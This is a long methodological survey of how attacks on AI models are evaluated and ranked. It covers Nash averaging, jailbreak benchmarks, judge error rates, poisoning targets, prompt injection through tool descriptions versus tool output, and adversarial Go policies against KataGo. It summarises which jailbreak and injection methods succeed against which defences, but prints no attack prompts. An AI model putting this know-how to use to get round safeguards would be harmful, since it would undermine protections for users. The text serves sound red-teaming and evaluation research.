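Balduzzi and colleagues designed *Nash averaging* to produce rankings that don't change when somebody adds copies of a task or an easy task. For attacks, it works as a game between two players. One chooses an attack and the other a defender, and the first player's gain, which is the second player's loss, is the success rate $S_{ad}$ in the table. Each player may also divide the choice, for example by using one attack 70% of the time and another 30%. If $p_a$ and $q_d$ are the shares that the players give to each attack and defender, they look for a solution to

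$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{a}\sum_{d}p_a\,q_d\,S_{ad}$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own shares. If there are several solutions, the method takes the one that spreads the shares most evenly. Each attack's score is its average success rate over the defenders, weighted by the shares $q_d$.

The method works as intended when defenders have different weaknesses. Suppose one attack succeeds 60% of the time against defender E and 20% against defender F, while another succeeds 20% against E and 60% against F. The defending player uses E and F equally, so both attacks score 40%. If testers add a copy of E, the two copies share E's half of the weight and the scores stay the same. With an ordinary mean, adding the copy would raise the first attack's score to 47% and lower the second's to 33%.

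In the example with A, B and C, the result is more extreme, with all the weight on C and D3. Every attack has its lowest success rate on D3, so the defending player always chooses D3, and the attacking player's best reply is C. The attacks' scores are therefore their success rates on D3, which are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.20. Adding copies of D0 or D1 would not change the result, because neither has any weight.

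Nash averaging would give no weight to any defender except the hardest even if A, B and C came in the same order on every defender. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if one strength per competitor and one difficulty per task explain all the scores, Nash averaging puts all the weight on the best competitor and the hardest task, apart from ties.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises the method because it may judge systems on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and because users can't give important tasks more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users lose control of the weights and may have good reason to disagree with the weights chosen. They also note that a slight change in the data can make the weights jump.

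The objection is a serious one for attacks. Testers need results on D0 to know that an attack works at all before they interpret its failure on D3. Results on D1 may matter more to the public than those on D3. If 80% of the chatbots in use resembled D1 and 20% resembled D3, A would succeed on 72% of requests and C on 36%. A ranking that puts A last would poorly reflect the harm each attack could do.

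Nash averaging can also give too much weight to a useless defender. If testers added a chatbot that refuses everything, it would receive all the weight and every attack would score zero. If attacks A, B and C each made 1,000 requests to a nearly unbreakable defender, and A broke it once, B twice and C never, B would come first by luck. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend including every available task, since they see no harm in it apart from the extra computation. That is reasonable for copies and easy tasks, but here the testers would have to remove some hard defenders first, and their choice would again influence the ranking.

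Still, Nash averaging suits a developer who can deploy any of the four defenders and wants to know which attack to worry about. The developer would deploy D3, and C is the most dangerous attack on it. For most other purposes, testers should weight each defender by how likely attackers are to meet it under their threat model.

Nash averaging is more informative when no single task is the hardest for everyone. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published results for 20 players, most of them AI programs and one human, on 54 Atari video games. The method spread the weight over several games, and the human tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs, which had made the programs look better than people.

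### Three published designs

*HarmBench* (2024) was an early attempt to standardise comparisons of automated attacks on language models. It defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the percentage of an attack's test cases that make a given target model produce a given harmful behaviour. The target always picks the most probable next token, so repeating a test should give the same answer. This removes one source of randomness, but it doesn't settle how to rank attacks across several models, because each ASR applies to only one.

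*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu et al., 2025) compared 17 jailbreak attacks on nine models. It used 160 questions that providers' policies forbid models to answer, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. LAA, which improves a hand-written prompt by random search, had the highest average success rate, 87%.

Five of the attacks ran on only five of the nine models, and the published averages don't correct for this. AIM, a hand-written prompt that circulated online, averages 62% over all nine models, while GCG averages 57% over five. On the five models where both attacks ran, AIM averages 41%, so GCG is ahead. Those five include the three most resistant models in the study, which put GCG at a disadvantage in the published averages.

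A rating model could correct for the missing results, but its assumptions would be hard to defend for this table. AIM succeeded on 99% of questions with Vicuna and on none with Llama 3, while GCG succeeded on 87% and 51%. Because the order of the two attacks reverses between models, a single strength score for each attack can't describe these results. Comparing attacks only on the models they share is simpler and doesn't assume a common scale.

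Chu and colleagues also asked the models the questions without any attack, and got a forbidden answer 42% of the time. Four of the 17 attacks did worse than that on the models they were tested on, and two others averaged 43%, barely better than using no attack. Every comparison of attacks should include this "no attack" row, for the same reason that a comparison of defences should include an undefended model.

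The team then tested 16 of the attacks against eight defences and averaged the results over models. The choice of defender again changed the ranking. LAA fell to 0% when all eight defences ran together, while DrAttack, which disguises the wording of a request, still succeeded 36% of the time. The table shows the averages without a defence, the mean over the eight defences used one at a time (calculated from the published figures), and the result with Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content.

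| Attack | No added defence | Mean over eight defences | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 46% | 10% |
| TAP | 65% | 52% | 38% |
| PAIR | 64% | 49% | 33% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 57% | 41% |

Solving the game for all 16 attacks and the eight separate defences puts all the attack weight on DrAttack and all the defence weight on Llama Guard 3. Nash averaging would therefore rank the attacks by their results against Llama Guard 3 alone. The objection that Nash averaging discards too much applies to real data as well as to the invented example.

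AttackBench, a benchmark for gradient attacks on image classifiers, uses a different kind of score. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe how it compares each attack with the best known result on the same classifier:

1. Every attack runs on every classifier with the same query budget, which counts both the classifier's outputs and the gradient computations. The benchmark records the best altered picture that the attack found, even if the attack itself returned a worse one.
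2. For each attack, a curve shows how the classifier's accuracy falls as the permitted change to the picture grows.
3. The lowest accuracy that any of the attacks achieved at each size of change forms a second curve, which stands for the best known attack.
4. The area between the two curves determines the attack's local optimality on that classifier. A score of 1 means that it matched the best known result at every size of change.
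5. The mean of these scores over all classifiers is the attack's global optimality, which determines its rank.

This design keeps a hard classifier from lowering every attack's score. An attack that succeeds on 20% of pictures gets the full score for that classifier if no other attack does better. The last row of the table of rules applies a simplified version to A, B and C by dividing each ASR by the highest ASR on the same defender. C ranks first with 0.76 because it gets full credit for its modest success on D2 and D3.

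The global score still depends on which classifiers the designers chose, because it is a mean over them. In the invented example, adding a second copy of D1 would lower C's score to 0.70, and B would lead with 0.73. The local scores also depend on the other attacks in the benchmark. If every attack tested is weak against a particular classifier, the best of them still scores 1 there, and its score will fall when someone adds a better attack. A high score means that an attack is close to the best one tested, but the best possible attack may be much stronger.

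Cinà and colleagues report results for 102 attacks on nine networks, using images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A small group of attacks, including the widely used APGD, consistently did best. But one software library's version of APGD had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while another's had only 26%. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the loss function the attack optimizes. An entry in a ranking therefore describes a particular implementation, and a method can look weak because it was implemented badly.

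### Easy targets

The mean can also mislead when the targets within a single test differ in difficulty. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues study attacks that alter a small part of a classifier's training data so that the classifier later gives one chosen picture a particular wrong label. They tried to have each of 100 plane pictures from CIFAR-10 mislabelled as each of the other nine classes, running eight trials for each of the 900 cases.

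The attack succeeded in 78.94% of trials on average. It succeeded every time in 58.67% of cases and in fewer than 40% of trials in 17.44% of cases, so the average describes few individual cases well. If two attacks always succeeded on the easy majority of cases, those cases would not distinguish the attacks and would shrink the difference between their averages.

Xu and colleagues found that they could identify hard targets without running an attack, because pictures that a classifier labels correctly throughout ordinary training are usually harder to poison. For some wrong labels, the average success rate on these pictures was as low as 47.28%, compared with 93.83% on pictures that the classifier often got wrong. They recommend evaluating attacks on the hardest targets. Researchers can't bias this selection towards their own method, because it uses no attack results. To choose hard defenders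 in the same way, researchers would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the attacks they are ranking, such as the hours that independent experts needed to break each defender.

The questions in *JailbreakRadar* differ just as much. In six of its 16 categories, including political activities and impersonation, models answered 78% to 94% of the forbidden questions with no attack at all. Attacks lowered these rates to between 64% and 70% on average, perhaps because the models detected the jailbreak prompts and refused. In the category of illegal activities, attacks raised the rate from 3% to 42%. An average over all 160 questions therefore combines categories where attacks greatly increased the answer rate with others where they reduced it.

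*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) concludes that researchers also systematically test diffusion-based attacks on easier models. It surveys 50 papers, most of them on these attacks, which use models that generate images or text by gradually removing noise. MiniGPT-4, a small open-weight model that can read images, is a target in 12 of the papers, Claude in five and Gemini in four.

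One attack in the survey shows how much the choice of defenders can matter. It succeeded 94% of the time on MiniGPT-4, 46.31% on GPT-4o and 19.65% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It averaged about 85% over four open-weight models and 33% over these two closed ones, so it would have looked much stronger if it had been tested only on the open-weight models.

The evidence that researchers prefer easy targets is less complete. The survey covers one family of attacks. Its most common target is GPT-4, used in 13 papers, which Alotaibi and Ahmed count as open-weight although it is closed. Convenience probably explains much of the pattern, since open-weight models are cheap to test and some attacks need access to a model's internals. But a ranking based on convenient targets is biased even if nobody intended it. Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing the defenders before they run a new attack, or by using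 a list someone else chose.

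## When the order on weak defenders fails to carry over

In the invented example, attack A beats C on the weak defenders but loses to it on the strong ones. Real comparisons contain such reversals, as well as cases where an attack's lead on a weak defender disappears on a strong one.

A simple model helps to tell the causes apart. Suppose every case, such as a request or a picture, has a fixed difficulty, and each attack breaks all cases up to its own strength. If $F(s)$ is the share of cases with difficulty of at most $s$, an attack of strength $s_2$ leads a weaker one of strength $s_1$ by

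$$\text{lead}=F(s_2)-F(s_1)$$

The stronger attack's lead is the share of cases that only it breaks. The lead falls to zero when both attacks break everything (a ceiling effect) or nothing (a floor effect). It also shrinks if a defence changes the spread of difficulty so that few cases lie between the two attacks' strengths. It can never become negative, so a reversal too large to be chance means that some cases are hard for one attack and easy for the other.

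### Leads that disappear

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) tested an improvement to attacks that use only a classifier's output. These attacks make small changes to a picture and keep the ones that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. As in a gradient trap, the lost confidence may spread over many wrong labels without any of them overtaking the correct one. The improved version runs normally for a short time, identifies the leading wrong label, and then targets that label.

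They tried this with three attacks on five standard classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Targeting did not help one of the attacks, Bandits, which already steers its search by estimating the gradient. The table shows the other two, SimBA and Square Attack, on 100 pictures per classifier:

| Classifier | SimBA | SimBA with targeting | Square Attack | Square Attack with targeting |
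|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 81% | 94% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% | 100% | 100% |

Square Attack already succeeded on every picture for four of the classifiers, so targeting could not raise its success rate on them. A researcher who tested targeting only on AlexNet would have missed the gain of 13 percentage points on ResNet-50.

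An attack with room to improve may still gain little from targeting. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were about equally hard for SimBA, yet targeting added 27 points on the first and only six on the second. Across all runs, an image's difficulty explained just 3.6% of the variation in how many steps targeting saved.

Tariolle and Yger then attacked two adversarially trained classifiers using 50 pictures. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of the pictures and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, and targeting made no statistically significant difference to either. These averages are well away from 0% and 100%, so they don't look like floor or ceiling effects.

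The results for individual pictures show why the order did not carry over. On the standard ResNet-50, many pictures took between 100 and 5,000 steps to break, and a better-directed search helps most with these. On the adversarially trained version, only nine or ten pictures broke after the first 100 steps, and the rest either broke sooner or survived until the budget ran out. The attack failed on 21 or 22 pictures with or without targeting, nearly the same ones each time.

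With only 50 pictures, the test could have missed a small benefit, but the nearly identical failures make a large one unlikely. Both classifiers came from the same earlier project, and other kinds of defence may spread difficulty differently. The average success rate doesn't reveal this problem, but researchers can check for it by plotting how many steps each case took.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a report from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, contains an example of a floor effect. Franco attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a set of fixed templates, making almost 47,000 attempts on each model. The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt was 0.17% for Opus 4.8 and 0.04% for Fable 5. With only 100 independent attempts on each, both models would have scored zero about 80% of the time. An attack that searched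 for a successful prompt separated them more clearly, succeeding on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

### Defences that counter one kind of attack

Two attacks that perform about equally well on an undefended model can perform very differently on a defended one. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two attacks succeeded on 95% and 89% of requests on an undefended model, but on 67% and 3% under one defence. When the defence was a separate classifier that screened requests, the second attack got past it more often than the first, but had a higher overall success rate in only four of six combinations of model and classifier.

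The effect on a longer list of attacks is less dramatic. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, ranked nine fixed attacks on three open-weight models, two from Google's Gemma series and one from Alibaba's Qwen series. Their defence estimates how often each first word leads to a harmful answer, and makes the risky first words less likely. It needs too many trial answers to be practical, and Zhou and Wang use it only to study how attacks respond to a defence.

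For each of 100 harmful requests, they ranked the attacks by the chance of a harmful answer without the defence, and again by the chance that remained with it. They repeated this on 20 random divisions of the data, which gave 2,000 pairs of rankings per model. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The third column is calculated from the published overall orders:

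| Model | Mean rank correlation for single requests | Rank correlation of the overall orders | Cases with no top attack in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 14.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 13.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 30.4% |

The overall orders were fairly stable. On Gemma 4 the first four attacks kept their places, and on the other two models the first two swapped places. The largest move was on Gemma 3, where one attack rose from eighth place to third. A tester who wanted only a rough ranking of these nine attacks could have used the undefended models.

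On the Gemma models, a tester who wanted the best attack for each request would have done much worse by choosing the one that was strongest without the defence. When Zhou and Wang chose this way on Gemma 3, the chance of a harmful answer with the defence on was 57%, compared with 87% when they chose with the defence in mind. On Gemma 4, the figures were 48% and 64%.

The two methods shared no top attack in only 14.1% of cases, which can account for at most 14 points of the 30-point gap on Gemma 3. The rest must come from ties, where several attacks ranked first without the defence but only some still worked with it. This is a ceiling effect, since the attacks chosen without regard to the defence produced a harmful answer 97% of the time when it was off. That made it impossible to tell from the undefended model which of the tied attacks would still work against the defence.

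On Qwen 3.8, the chance of a harmful answer with the defence on was only about 4% whichever way the attack was chosen, so much of the disagreement about the top attack may be noise among attacks that rarely worked. The comparison also covers only one defence, an unusual one, and the judge counted any attempt to comply as a success, even if the answer was useless.

The type of attack also affects how far apart defenders appear. Franco ran two attacks on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 requests. One searches through many candidate prompts and learns from the model's replies, and the other makes a single attempt at persuasion:

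| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Single persuasive prompt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

Search succeeded more often than persuasion on all three models, so the order of the attacks carried over, but the size of the lead did not. Search succeeded 12 times as often as persuasion on Fable 5, but only 1.15 times as often on Fable 5.1. Similarly, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 look about equally robust under search, while persuasion succeeded two and a half times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.8.

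The robustness ranking of the models also changes with the subject. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation. Opus 4.8 complied with some hacking requests that almost never succeeded on either Fable model.

Part of Fable 5.1's poor result may be due to the attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer language model to write the attacks. Rerunning Fable 5 with the new attacker would have shown how much of the difference came from the change of attacker.

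### The same attack through a different channel

Defender rankings can change even when the attack text stays the same. An agent reads a description of each tool as well as what the tool returns, such as the contents of a web page. An attacker who controls a tool can hide instructions in either place. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical text in one place or the other and tested 13 models on all four groups of AgentDojo tasks.

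Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%, 95% confidence interval 40% to 53%) changed order between the two channels. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so the ranking from one channel was almost no help in predicting the ranking from the other. The ASR for Gemini 3 Flash was 8.8% through tool output and 74.6% through tool descriptions, while the ASR for GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% to 6.8%.

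Some of the reversals probably involve models with similar scores, where chance could change the order. A few extreme models also contribute many of the reversals. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 had by far the largest increases when the text moved to tool descriptions, and together they appear in 23 of the 78 pairs. Even if all 23 changed order, at least 12 reversals would remain among the other 11 models.

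Testing tool output alone only slightly underestimated how weak most models were. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's ASR through tool output with the higher of its two ASRs. The median difference was 1.4 percentage points, but the difference was 29 points for GPT-5.4 and 66 for Gemini 3 Flash. Only two models had an ASR below 10% through tool output, and both exceeded 10% when the attacker could use either channel.

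The channel also affected whether a simple defence worked. On the banking tasks, with three models, repeating the user's request lowered the ASR through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the ASR through tool descriptions was 54.6% with the defence and 51.1% without it. Delimiters made almost no difference on either channel. A filter that withholds tools from the agent reduced both rates to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

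This study used two channels and mainly one type of injected text, so the 45% is not a general rate at which rankings change. The study does show that a model's resistance to attacks through one channel is weak evidence of its resistance through another. Testers who rank agents by security need to include every channel that an attacker in their threat model could use.

### Attacks that never had to adapt

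An attack developed on a weak defender may rely on a mistake that stronger defenders don't make. The best-documented case comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, to beat KataGo by playing ordinary legal moves. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo can choose a move at once or first search through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. Without search, it plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. The first adversary beat this version in 99.9% of games. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

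This success did not carry over to even a slightly stronger version of KataGo. When KataGo searched just eight positions per move, the same adversary won only 15% of games. It could win 88%, but only by simulating KataGo's search in full, which took much more compute.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second adversary against the defended version. That adversary found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo failed to predict. It won all 1,048 test games against the defended version when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games against the original KataGo searching ten million positions per move.

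Both adversaries won nearly every game against the version without search, so comparing them there would have shown a tie. The second adversary was far better against search, and the researchers found it only because their defence had blocked the easier trick. Adaptive attacks on simple defences for language models follow the same pattern, since attackers usually have to adapt to beat a stronger defence.

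#### Beating a superhuman program and losing to amateurs

Both adversaries beat KataGo at Go but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat, so no single scale of strength can rank all these players consistently.

Wang and colleagues used their adversary's losses to amateurs as evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. If it had beaten everyone, it might simply have been a better Go player than KataGo. The amateurs are therefore a useful baseline, although their wins don't measure how hard KataGo is to beat.

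#### Later versions of KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting version never lost to the original adversary. But further training against this version raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. That training used 8% as much computation as the defence and barely changed the adversary's strategy.

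Another adversary used a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did not hold up as well as the ring attacks when KataGo searched more, so the order of attacks again depended on the defender's strength. After the developer added positions from the newer attacks, another version of the ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 program searching 65,536 positions per move.

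Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds, each time training a defender against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against that defender. The adversaries usually beat all earlier defenders but mostly failed against later ones, provided the defender used some search. In this series, success against a late defender predicted success against the early ones, but the reverse prediction was weak. This is partly because each adversary started as a copy of the previous one.

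A few defenders in the middle of the series seemed especially strong because their own adversaries did poorly against them, but the final adversary beat every defender in the series. The researchers think that the intermediate adversaries got stuck during training and that the defenders they faced were no more robust than the last defender.

The final defender beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a separately trained adversary won 81% of games against it when the defender searched 512 positions per move. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. More search helped the defender, and the last adversary in the series won only 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. Another defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, but ring attacks beat that too.

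Weak defenders can still help an attacker learn, even when results against them don't predict results against strong ones. A new adversary loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started training theirs against an early version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. The separately trained adversary in the later study also started from an adversary that had only just learned to beat KataGo running without search.

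### What does carry over

The strongest evidence that difficulty carries over between models is for harmful requests. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent several models up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. They ranked the requests by the number of attempts each needed, with those that never succeeded tied for last. The rank correlation between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8, so requests that were hard on one model tended to be hard on others.

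This is useful for designing tests. A researcher can run a cheap model first to find out which requests are easy, then add harder ones before paying for tests on an expensive model. That lowers the risk of a ceiling effect.

The correlation was only 0.3 to 0.5 when one of the two models was a version of Llama 3 defended with Circuit Breakers. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this defence gives a different kind of protection. This version was the clearest case of a specially defended model in the comparison, so the correlation was weakest where testers would most need it, between ordinary models and a defended one.

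The number of attempts needed to succeed did not carry over as well as the order of difficulty, even between ordinary models. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. A tester who had measured the effort on GPT-4o could guess which requests would be hardest on Gemini, but not how many attempts an attacker would need.

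These correlations also come from a single attack. They show that requests keep much of their order of difficulty when the model changes, but they don't show that rankings of attacks or defenders also hold. A request can be hard for this attack on every model and still be easy for another attack.

A model's weaknesses also carry over to some extent between tasks. Sakib and colleagues used three groups of tasks to predict which channel would be more dangerous for each model in the fourth group. They were right in 77% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 92%. The method worked much less well for models from a provider they had not tested before.

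### When a weak defender predicts a strong one

Ranked by success rate, attacks keep the same order against a weak and a strong defender if the added protection makes every attack harder by a similar amount, although the differences between their success rates may grow or shrink. The order against the weak defender predicts the order against the strong one much less reliably if the strong defender adds a new kind of protection, such as Circuit Breakers or the rule against early passing in Go.

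The weak defender must also be hard enough to beat that the test can separate the attacks. If two attacks both succeed 95% of the time, testers can make the test harder by allowing fewer attempts or choosing more difficult requests. They should give each attack the same opportunity to adapt to the strong defender. Otherwise, an attack that needs a small adjustment will appear to have stopped working.

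Testers usually can't know in advance whether a new defence will affect all attacks equally, but a small trial on the strong defender can catch the worst errors. With success rates of 67% and 3%, as under the defence in *Depth, Not Breadth*, 20 requests per attack would give about 13 successes for one and at most one or two for the other. This trial is too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points, but it would show that the near-tie on the undefended model was misleading.

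## When two success rates can be compared

A small trial on a strong defender is useful only if its success rates can be compared with those from the weak defender. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must estimate comparable quantities, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of the quantity it is meant to estimate.

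They illustrate this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the doctors had counted survivors after two years on the new treatment but after three on the standard one, nobody would accept the comparison, and adding more patients would not help. The trial could also fail on validity, for example if the doctors lost track of more patients in one group and counted them as alive.

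Testers define what an attack success rate (ASR) measures by stating what counts as success, which requests matter and what the attacker may do. Two tests can be comparable without being identical. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but it can apply the same definition to both. Identical tests can also give a misleading comparison, for instance if developers trained the newer of two models on the test questions.

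### One answer against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from the paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies a model's sampling settings. The paper reports an ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its search.

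Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers per request at each setting to find out how much the settings themselves contribute. At nearly every setting, about 20% of single answers from the larger of two chat models succeeded. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

Higher temperatures spread about the same number of successes over more requests, so more requests had at least one success within 49 attempts. Most of the attack's advantage therefore came from combining random answers with many attempts.

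The number of attempts also matters for runs without an attack. *JailbreakRadar* allowed its attacks up to about 50 attempts per question but asked each question only once for its "no attack" row. On Llama 2 7B, its best attack scored 88% and asking once scored 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues asked that model the same 160 questions without an attack, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one forbidden answer to 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of *JailbreakRadar*'s 17 attacks scored below 60%.

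The effect also appears at an ordinary sampling temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 without any attack. No request succeeded when sent once. When they sent each request 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and a person who read the responses informally found about 42%.

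Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which puts the request in a fictional setting, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception scored 32% with one answer per request, and rewriting scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When both had at most five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. Rewriting also had one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may explain only part of its fall. The team ran each version once, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why DeepInception went from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead.

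### Requests that measure something else

A list of requests can also fail to represent the behaviour that testers want to measure. Models answered most questions in *JailbreakRadar*'s political activities category without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten questions against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one question. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

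Many of the questions asked whether the model could do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, and gave no details of the campaign. A model that says yes and asks for more information has not yet done anything forbidden. The high ASR in this category is therefore weak evidence that the models are unsafe.

Success rates for different categories of harm are hard to compare, even when every request is harmful, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model may do worse on fraud than on weapons only because the fraud questions are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison would make sense if each set of requests were a sample of what users ask. The difference would then show which kind of harmful answer the model gives more often in actual use.

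The choice of requests can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Atlas*, tested filters on samples of 200 prompts from different collections. Llama Guard 2 caught 98% of the prompts in a plainly harmful set but only 3% in a jailbreak set. A Microsoft filter caught 1% and 79% respectively. The two filters are probably built to detect different things, so averaging over the sets would not show which is better. Testers have to decide which kind of prompt their own system will face.

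### Scoring the same attacks three ways

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 and scored the results with three procedures. The first, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third uses a language model to grade how specific and convincing the answer is, with refusals scoring zero. The table shows average ASRs over the three models for five of the attacks, all eight together, and the requests without an attack. Some of the averages are calculated from the published results.

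| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the grader, where it does worse than no attack. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers from Vicuna that the classifier had scored. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such an answer passes keyword matching because it contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker.

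No procedure is consistently stricter than the others. The classifier gave DeepInception a success rate of 0%, whereas the grader gave it 37.3%. The procedures also handled multiple answers to the same request differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Keyword matching counted a success if any answer passed, while the classifier judged one answer that a separate scoring model had picked.

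The grader's verdict is probably the measure closest to what an attacker cares about, but the study didn't check it against independent human labels. The language model used as the grader also wrote the persuasion attack's prompts, which may have helped that attack rank first, but the same model guided PAIR, which ranked only sixth under the grader.

Vicuna was the easiest to break on average under all three procedures, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2, so a tester who only wanted to rank these models could have used any of the procedures. But the size of the difference depended on the procedure. Vicuna's ASR was about twice that of Llama 2 under keyword matching and almost five times as high under the grader.

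In other comparisons, the choice of judge has also changed which model appeared more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results for one attack where a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Judges that make different errors on different systems

Using the same judge throughout does not solve the problem if its error rates vary between systems. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is on average

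$$\text{ASR}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. The judge must therefore recognise 76% of successes and miscount 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

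Testers who know the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{t-f}$$

This correction gives 50% for both systems only when testers use each system's own error rates. Correcting the second system's 60% with the first system's error rates would give 73%.

Judge errors also affect the estimate of what a defence adds. Suppose the same judge, which counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, scores an attack that truly succeeds 80% of the time without a defence and never with it. The measured ASRs are 78% and 30%. The defence stops every attack, but it appears to let through 38% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Testing a defender that refuses everything would reveal some of these false positives.

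A defence may also change the judge's error rates. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to produce incoherent text in response to harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such text may be harder for a judge to classify than ordinary answers. A judge checked only on the undefended model may then be unreliable on the defended one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how much judges' error rates vary, using 6,642 human-labelled answers from four open-weight models and five ways of asking, including plain requests. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many judges did little better than guessing. One judge was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests and 58% on Gemma's.

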